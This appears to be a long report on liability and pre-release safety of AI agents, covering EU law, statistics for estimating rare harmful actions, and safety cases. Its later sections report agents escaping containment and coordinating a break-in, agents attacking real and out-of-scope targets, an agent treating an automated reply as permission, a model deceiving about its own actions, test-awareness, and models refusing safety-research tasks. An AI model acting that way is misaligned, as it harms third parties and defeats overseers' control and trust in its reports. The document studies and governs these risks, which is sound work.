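A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect is due to software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. A developer that makes its agent more dangerous with an update therefore remains liable.

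### The development-risk defence

Under Article 11, a manufacturer does not have to pay for a defect if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover it. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. A typical case would be a medicine with a side effect that no existing test could reveal.

The standard is demanding because Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew. A developer that never tested its agent therefore does not benefit from its ignorance.

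The relevant period can also extend long after release. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. For a subscription agent, that may be the whole time it is in use. If researchers publish evidence of a dangerous tendency in June and the developer changes nothing, the developer will have difficulty using the defence for a deletion by the agent in July. It could still try, because Article 11 refers to both the date of release and the period of control without specifying how they relate.

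Because a defect is a property of the product, the developer's defence in the Munich case depends on whether anyone could have discovered that the agent was prone to deleting personal files without asking. After 290 public reports of agents misusing files, someone clearly could have. The developer would argue that nobody could have discovered in advance that the agent would delete this folder while installing a game. That is probably true, but it concerns only what happened in one run.

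Courts faced a similar problem under the EU's previous product liability directive, from 1985. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the development risks defence in a case over an exploding bottle of mineral water. Manufacturers knew that bottles could have hairline cracks, and it did not matter that they could not find the crack in this one. The English High Court took the same approach in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), where patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags. In 1999, however, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV, because no test at the time could have detected the virus in that donation.

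The German and English approach fits the wording better, since Article 11 concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, not whether anyone could predict when it would cause harm. Under that approach, a defect is discoverable if the tendency behind it is well known, even if nobody predicted the particular step. A developer that knows its agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of 10,000 is like a blood bank that knows some of its bags are infected.

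The defence is stronger when the kind of behaviour is new, as cooperation between escaping agents was before the reports on the Hugging Face break-in. Even then, the parties would argue over how broadly to describe the defect, as they do over the harm in American negligence cases. In the case of the deleted videos, the developer could say the defect was that the model treated old phone backups as disposable, which might have been undiscoverable. The claimant could say it was that the agent deleted folders without asking, which would have been obvious to anyone who examined the harness, and correcting that would have saved the videos.

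The defence also varies between countries. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetically engineered products. A member state can also introduce a new exception for a specific product category if the exception is proportionate and serves the public interest. A state could therefore try to remove the defence for AI agents but keep it for medicines.

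### Proving the defect

The woman would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult with an agent, because a second run might not repeat the deletion and the developer holds most of the records. The directive therefore lets her ask a court to order disclosure once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The order can require the developer to compile new documents from its records, such as a summary of similar deletions in its tests.

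The court must presume that the agent was defective if the developer doesn't disclose relevant evidence as required. It must do the same if the woman shows that the agent breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an "obvious malfunction" caused the loss during ordinary use. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. Deleting family videos to install a game may be just as obvious a malfunction, though the developer could argue that the agent did what it was supposed to do by freeing disk space.

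A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link with the damage, is likely. Recital 48 of the Product Liability Directive lists machine learning among the technologies that can cause such difficulty, and adds that claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics to benefit from the presumption. The developer can rebut any of the presumptions, for example with logs showing that the claimant, not the agent, deleted the files.

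*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that the term "defect" will remain hard to interpret for complex, adaptive systems. The presumptions make it easier to establish what happened, but a court still has to decide how safe an agent must be.

Finland and Sweden plan to make the complexity presumption easier to obtain, though Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this. German courts will be able to order third parties such as suppliers to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If the woman sued only the company that sold the agent, she could still ask for the model developer's test results. However, a supplier can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its failure to disclose evidence does not create a presumption against the seller.

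### When the new rules apply

The directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the old rules covered those placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May by changing the date to "after 8 December 2026".

An agent released earlier stays under the old rules until a substantial modification turns it into a new product. A software update can count as such a modification if it changes what the agent does and increases the risk in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment.

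Many member states will probably miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and another 12 countries had drafts. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but the new rules would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

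Delay affects victims directly, because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a member state has adopted it. If the same deletion happened in a country that was late in adopting the directive, the family would have to sue under existing national law. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the AI Act

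The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of high-risk AI systems but does not compensate victims. Before release, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

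The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider must set measures and probability thresholds that suit the intended purpose, then test the system against them. The Act therefore requires the provider to foresee kinds of harm and, to some extent, their rates, but not the system's individual steps.

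*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that these concepts are too static for agents, which reach goals by routes that nobody programmed. This is only partly right, since a provider can list "deletes personal files" as a risk without knowing which task will lead to it. But the concept of misuse doesn't help much with the Munich case, because the woman used the agent exactly as intended and the agent itself created the danger. An intended purpose as broad as "help with computer tasks" also gives a tester little idea of which situations to try.

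Intended purpose causes a bigger problem when it determines whether the high-risk duties apply at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service.

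A provider could therefore avoid the high-risk duties largely by excluding high-risk uses in writing, but its agent might still carry out an excluded use. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests agents over several turns, gives the example of an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, a high-risk use. It concludes that the agent's provider must then meet the duties for high-risk systems. If the provider had properly excluded recruitment, the employer might become responsible instead, because the Act treats a business that gives a system a new high-risk purpose as the system's provider. Neither answer works well if the employee only asked the agent to clear an inbox and the agent, without being asked, ranked the applicants it found there. Nobody chose recruitment as a purpose, so the check before release may never have taken place.

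Official guidance on agents is still limited. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor the draft technical standards define "agent", because the Act regulates AI systems rather than ways of building them. It cites a description of agents by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, as systems that pursue goals with little human interaction. The paper also reads the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as covering both agents that ask before each action and agents that never ask. That reading seems fair, but it only places agents under the Act and does not tell a provider which tests an open-ended agent needs.

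According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties have also been postponed, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, claimants can't use a breach of these duties to obtain the presumption that a product is defective. The Munich family might not benefit even afterwards, because installing games isn't a high-risk use.

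In 2022, the Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 after concluding that the Parliament and member states would not agree, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 over whether to revive it. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

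Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. This would fill a gap in the product liability directive. Hugging Face could not use the directive to claim compensation for an attack like the one in July, because the directive does not compensate companies. The directive also may not cover a model that its developer is still testing, because the model may not yet be on the market.

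## Estimating rare actions before release

The EU's AI Act calls for providers of high-risk systems to test against probability thresholds, and an American court that applies Judge Hand's formula has to assign a number to the chance of an accident. But a harmful action that happens once in thousands of runs will probably not appear in a small test, and the developer then has to decide how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

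### The rule of three

Suppose that a harmful action has the same probability *p* in every run, and that the runs don't influence each other. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* clean runs can ask how large *p* could be before such a result became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5 per cent, the limit is where

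(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Events in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
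| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer with 3,000 clean runs can't rule out 1,000 harmful actions in a million uses. To rule out a rate higher than one in a million, it needs about three million clean runs.

The bound shows how high a rate the test could have missed, but the true rate may be far lower. A perfectly safe agent would get the same 0.1 per cent bound after 3,000 runs, and so would many unsafe ones. The hypothetical clean-up agent that deletes wanted data once in 10,000 runs would pass a 3,000-run test about 74 per cent of the time. Its developer could truthfully report a clean test, and the released agent could still delete wanted data several times a day.

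### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this difficulty long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a level of reliability that aircraft controls may need. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years when testing a single copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

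Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that remain are those that rarely appear. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. If a tester has no prior opinion of a program and watches it work for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it will last another *t* hours is

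*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a developer's record with earlier products does little to fill the gap. If all *n* earlier products met their safety target, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After ten safe models, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh is unsafe. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and engineers generally expect more unforeseen behaviour from a more novel design. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long period without failures can show that it didn't. Retraining a model after an incident raises the same doubt on a larger scale, since it can change the model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the incident.

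In the newsletter article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and thought its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results could be trusted. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that some readers had attributed to them. How much a developer can prove depends on the system and on the evidence the developer has the resources to collect.

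Considering only how much testing is needed and how much is possible, an AI developer is better placed than an aircraft maker. It seldom needs to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and it can test thousands of copies at once, whereas Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten. The developer's greater difficulty is that agents don't fit the assumptions behind the calculation.

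### Where agents depart from the assumptions

Long runs are expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the median cost of a successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in its hardest network simulation at $168, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and three million would cost about $500 million. A clean-up task is far cheaper, but even at 50 cents a run, three million runs would cost $1.5 million, and the developer might have to pay again for each new version. AISI has published a tool that saves effort by continuing a test only where the estimate is still uncertain, but it can't reduce the number of clean runs that a given bound requires.

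Conditions in use also differ from those in tests. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that they knew of no way to use a figure from one environment to derive one for another. If the clean-up agent is tested on tidy servers with sensible folder names, the developer can infer little from the bound about how the agent will act on a server where the only copies of clients' receipts are in "old_exports".

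Repeating the same tasks can hide this. Suppose the 3,000 runs are thirty attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the danger depends mostly on the task rather than on chance differences between attempts, the developer has in effect examined only 100 cases, and up to 3 per cent of the tasks its customers set could be dangerous.

The runs may not be independent either, as when agents told each other how to get out before the Hugging Face break-in.

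A test misses any harm it wasn't designed to look for, so a test for deleted files would record a clean run if the agent published the folder instead. Mistakes by an automated judge also affect the estimate. If the judge misses half of the harmful actions, the upper bound on their rate after 3,000 apparently clean runs rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean run alike, whether the agent came close to a harmful action or nowhere near one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, try to use the difference. They start from the observation that a request which nearly always gets a safe answer may still get a harmful one occasionally, if somebody sends it often enough. They call the chance of this the request's elicitation probability. Their method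 goes as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and collect between 100 and 1,000 requests of the sort expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each request. The tester can sample many answers and count, or, if the behaviour amounts to producing a specific text, calculate the probability directly from the scores the model gives to each token.
3. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
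4. Convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line that relates the score to how rare such a request is.
5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The line in step four has the form

*ψ*(*n*) = *c* + *d* ln *n*

where *ψ*(*n*) is the score that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, and *c* and *d* come from the ten points. The reason for expecting a straight line is a result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and one of these gives a line of this form. Jones and colleagues have theoretical reasons for expecting that pattern here, but whether it holds for a given behaviour is something the data have to show.

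To illustrate the extrapolation, suppose that, among 1,000 requests, the tenth riskiest produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers (10⁻⁴) and the riskiest once in 1,000 (10⁻³). Going from the top 1 per cent of requests to the top 0.1 per cent cuts the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in the number of requests cuts it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should therefore produce the behaviour in about 0.6 per cent of answers, and the riskiest of 100,000 in about 2 per cent. Testing each of the original 1,000 requests once would very probably have found nothing.

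From the same line, the tester can estimate what share of requests will produce the behaviour more than, say, half the time. It can also estimate the chance of at least one bad answer across a whole deployment:

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *pₙ*)

That chance can be high even when every individual request is nearly safe.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. From at most 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real figure 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method,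 which fitted one curve to all the requests instead of concentrating on the riskiest, was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average.

Whether a forecast is too high or too low matters to anyone who relies on it to approve a release. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the method based on the top ten requests.

The researchers then studied what they call misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant with a certain personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. They were off by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice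 the more likely one.

These are good results for a forecast of actions that never occurred in the test. An estimate that is off by a factor of ten would be useless for pricing insurance, but a developer can still use it to judge whether to expect one harmful action a year or one a day.

#### Why agents are harder

Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended tasks. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (November 2026) provides some encouraging evidence. The researchers gave a model situations in which it could either take a harmful action or refuse, and asked for a single tool call. The probability that the model chose the harmful option in a forced choice almost exactly matched how often it took the harmful action in 30 sampled responses. When the researchers inserted the harmful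 choice at the start of its answer, the model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent after an inserted refusal. But they caution that the match may not extend to agents without these constraints. An agent freeing disk space, for example, isn't asked to choose between two options at a single point.

Estimating rare actions can also take a lot of computation. The shortcut in step two works when the behaviour is a known piece of text. But an agent can delete something the user wanted through countless different commands, at the sixth step of a task or the sixtieth, so the developer has to run the whole task repeatedly. A hundred attempts at each of 1,000 tasks requires 100,000 full runs, and a hundred attempts at one task will usually miss an action with a probability of one in 10,000.

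Newer methods aim to reduce the sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating the chance of a harmful answer to a given request with far fewer samples than simple repetition, and warns that testing each request only once or a few times can create a false sense of security. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates what share of the model's possible internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text, would lead to the rare event. It aims at precise figures for single events, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast how risk grows with scale, so the two could complement each other. It also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating how probable that failure is, which applies to much safety testing. For example, a tester who searches hard enough may find a prompt that makes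 the clean-up agent wipe a disk, even though customers may never type that prompt.

All of these estimates depend on requests that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of requests, not changes in the kinds of requests, and extrapolated at most about a thousandfold. They suggest that a developer could keep applying the method after release, using each day's real requests to correct the forecast.

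### A measured rate for an unrequested attack

In July 2026, AISI discovered behaviour that it had not been counting. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI ran a hacking challenge with several models, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Most of these runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new".

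Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI could have expected this kind of harm from that set-up, as his criticism implies, but it would have been much harder to predict that attacks would occur in 8 per cent of runs rather than 0.8 or 80.

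AISI could measure these actions once it knew what to count. On 28 September it published results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before the public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives how often OpenAI's models completed a supply chain attack, which is an attack on software that others rely on. The software was outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked the models to attack it.

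| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The test ran in a simulation without internet access, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The 29.2 per cent rate therefore applies to an agent that is already stuck and has one safeguard missing, conditions that would hardly ever arise when a customer uses an agent to free disk space.

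Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The rate of attacks might have been much lower if a person had been there to refuse. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, complete attacks on simulated outside targets became only occasional.

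The zero for GPT-5.5 does not show that the model would never attack. If AISI ran each model 48 times, a number that would fit all three results, then by the rule of three, no attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, roughly what Sol showed. The gap between Astra and the other two models would be much harder to explain by chance.

In this test, 29% of runs included an attack, so anyone planning to run Astra in similar conditions could expect about one attack in every three or four runs. Nobody could have predicted at the start of a run whether it would include an attack, or which steps the agent would take. But a developer who knows the rate can't plausibly call the next attack unforeseeable, even if the agent takes new steps to carry it out.

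AISI's hardest network simulation shows even more clearly that an outcome can be predictable when the route to it is not. Its designers had planted no path into the simulated company's systems. According to Mathur, GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol never did. The arithmetic that bounds a failure rate also bounds a success rate, and 12 out of 12 implies a true success rate of at least 78 per cent. A set-up error had placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, so that figure is for an easier test.

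#### Two rankings of the same models

OpenAI's own results rank Astra and Sol in the opposite order. Its safety overview for Astra describes the model as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks, an automated check flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600 compared with one in 740.

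Both sets of results can be right, because they come from different environments. An agent seldom gets stuck in ordinary coding work the way it does in a hacking challenge, and Astra may be more careful than Sol in coding work but more determined in hacking challenges. Socket observes that OpenAI's results are evidence that Astra behaved better in the settings tested, but don't establish that it will respect its limits everywhere. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did, although it received fewer flags in total.

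A developer that publishes a single rate for a model therefore leaves out half of the information. A business that wants a coding assistant should look at the first pair of figures, and one that plans to let an agent probe its network's defences should look at the second.

### When the model recognises the test

More runs will narrow the bound only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. An agent may behave differently if it has evaluation awareness, which means it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence of its behaviour in use, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If the agent recognises every test, clean runs provide no evidence of its behaviour in use, however many there are.

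Agents can find many clues. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had sandboxed on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This is hard to correct for because testers can't easily tell how often a model has recognised the test. One sign is whether the model says, without being asked, that it might be in a test. At AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. One of them, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, raised this possibility unprompted less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. It may have recognised the test less often, or just as often but written about it less.

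The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. However, both of those Claude models often refused safety-relevant tasks, and a model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it. If a model declined half of 3,000 tasks, the remaining 1,500 clean runs would give a bound of 0.2 per cent.

Awareness can also raise a rate, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them more freely than real ones. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra results, but judged from the transcripts and earlier incidents that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The July incident gives that judgement some support. Sol was among the models that acted against real targets then, so its behaviour, at least, was not confined to simulations.

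OpenAI's system card for Astra likewise acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show about behaviour in other situations. Basing a simulation on real work tasks, as OpenAI did, probably helps because they look less artificial. But the alignment tests and the training both came from OpenAI, and a model could have learned which behaviour scores well on such tests.

Realistic tests would still leave open how to detect failures that no earlier model has shown, which AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question". Its Astra evaluation worked because earlier incidents had shown what to look for. OpenAI is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. A monitor can count actions in live use, where the agent has no test to recognise, but each action may already have harmed someone by the time it is counted.

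## Safety cases that do not depend on predicting each step

A measured rate alone does not show that an agent is safe enough to release. Somebody still has to explain why the tests resemble real use, how much harm is acceptable, and what the developer will do when the agent does something that no test revealed. Engineers in other dangerous industries set out this explanation in a safety case. A safety case is an argument about harm, so a developer can write one without being able to predict the agent's steps, though the unpredictability weakens the argument in several places.

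### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the developer of the clean-up agent claims that customers can restore any folder within 30 days of the agent removing it, and cites 500 successful restores in a test. The developer also needs to argue that the test supports the claim, for instance because it used the same storage system that customers use and folders as large as theirs. If the 500 folders held only small text files, the test is weak evidence that a customer could restore the 310 gigabytes in "old_exports". A reader can spot this problem only if the developer has written the argument down.

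A claim such as "the agent is safe in an accounting firm" is too broad to test directly. A safety case divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the car industry and healthcare later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Regulators set a goal, and each company argues how its system meets it. This suits AI agents better than a detailed rulebook because nobody can list all the steps the rules would have to cover.

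*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models. It argues that developers of these models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, but people can still disagree about what is acceptable and who should decide.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

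On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI now believes that structured safety documentation should be required before any such run on a frontier model continues. This makes sense even before a model has customers, because models already act as agents during training. OpenAI's models had started leaving each other notes during training two months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

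The guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents.

The technical safeguards are meant to stop training from teaching the model to misbehave, keep a misbehaving model away from anything it could harm, and alert someone quickly if it gets out. For the first purpose, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether the model recognises tests, and block the run when set thresholds are crossed, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

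As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This rule might have helped on 19 July, when OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, but it would not have helped on 27 June, because staff responded to that alert and wrongly advised that the run could continue.

One of the operational guidelines fits the June alert better. It requires staff to start the procedure for pausing all related runs if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The responders had found agents using a server to reach systems outside their task, which contradicted any claim that the agents were contained. Under this rule, an on-call employee's opinion should not have been enough to let the agents continue.

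Before a run begins or continues, a colleague also has to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't held by a single level of management.

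After a serious incident, researchers should run controlled experiments to find its cause. OpenAI promises to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish the findings when the investigation ends. thezvi would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for tactical reasons.

OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability, in other words, the difficulty of foreseeing what a new model will do. OpenAI may therefore continue a training run based on documents that fall short of its own ideal.

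### Reviews from research to release

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when people start using the model. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* from May dealt mainly with models released outside the company, and with internal ones only in some cases. On 18 November, OpenAI described a process that connects research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

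OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, when it is least sure how the model will behave, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Employees may then connect the model to the internet and company systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI depends more at this stage on the model's own alignment, limits built into the system and live monitoring. Evidence from research is therefore not enough for the review, because good behavior without an internet connection does not establish how the model will behave when connected.

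According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could make this decision without predicting any particular lie or unauthorised action, because the tests showed that both kinds of behaviour had become worse.

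OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements about whether its protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those judgements. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would also examine its work. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

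The fourth, Apollo Research, will test four claims, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These are much like the sub-claims of a safety case, and none of them refers to a particular act of subversion. They also depend on each other. If a model could hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence.

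The assessors will see less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested when he promised outsiders "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of them can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

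Von Arx's objection matters particularly for safety cases, because an assessor who reads only the finished case could miss things that staff know and leaders do not. Some of OpenAI's responders had such knowledge before the July break-in, and everyday messages between staff are a likely place to find it. Apollo can at least explain in its published reports how any redactions or refusals by OpenAI limited its conclusions.

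### A safety case for the disk-space agent

The maker of the clean-up agent could write a much smaller safety case. Its top claim might be that, in small offices, fewer than one in 100,000 of the agent's runs will permanently destroy data somebody still needs. This claim is about harm, so the maker doesn't have to predict which folder the agent will pick or at which step. All the evidence below is invented.

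| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions limit the damage | The agent can only move files to a separate disk, which keeps them for 30 days, so none of its steps destroys anything at once | Testers and other AI models tried to make the agent delete files or empty the disk, and all of them failed |
| Wrong removals are rare enough | The test servers resemble customers' servers, so the rate should carry over | 3 wrong removals in 30,000 runs |
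| People notice mistakes in time | The office manager receives a list of removed folders and has 30 days to restore them | In a trial, managers caught 95 of 100 mistakes that the developer had planted |
| Incidents change the case | If customers restore folders twice as often in a week as the tests predicted, the agent must ask before every removal | In a rehearsal, the developer switched every copy to asking within an hour |

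If the agent wrongly removes a folder in one run in 10,000 and managers overlook 5 per cent of those mistakes, one run in 200,000 ends in permanent loss, which comfortably meets the top claim.

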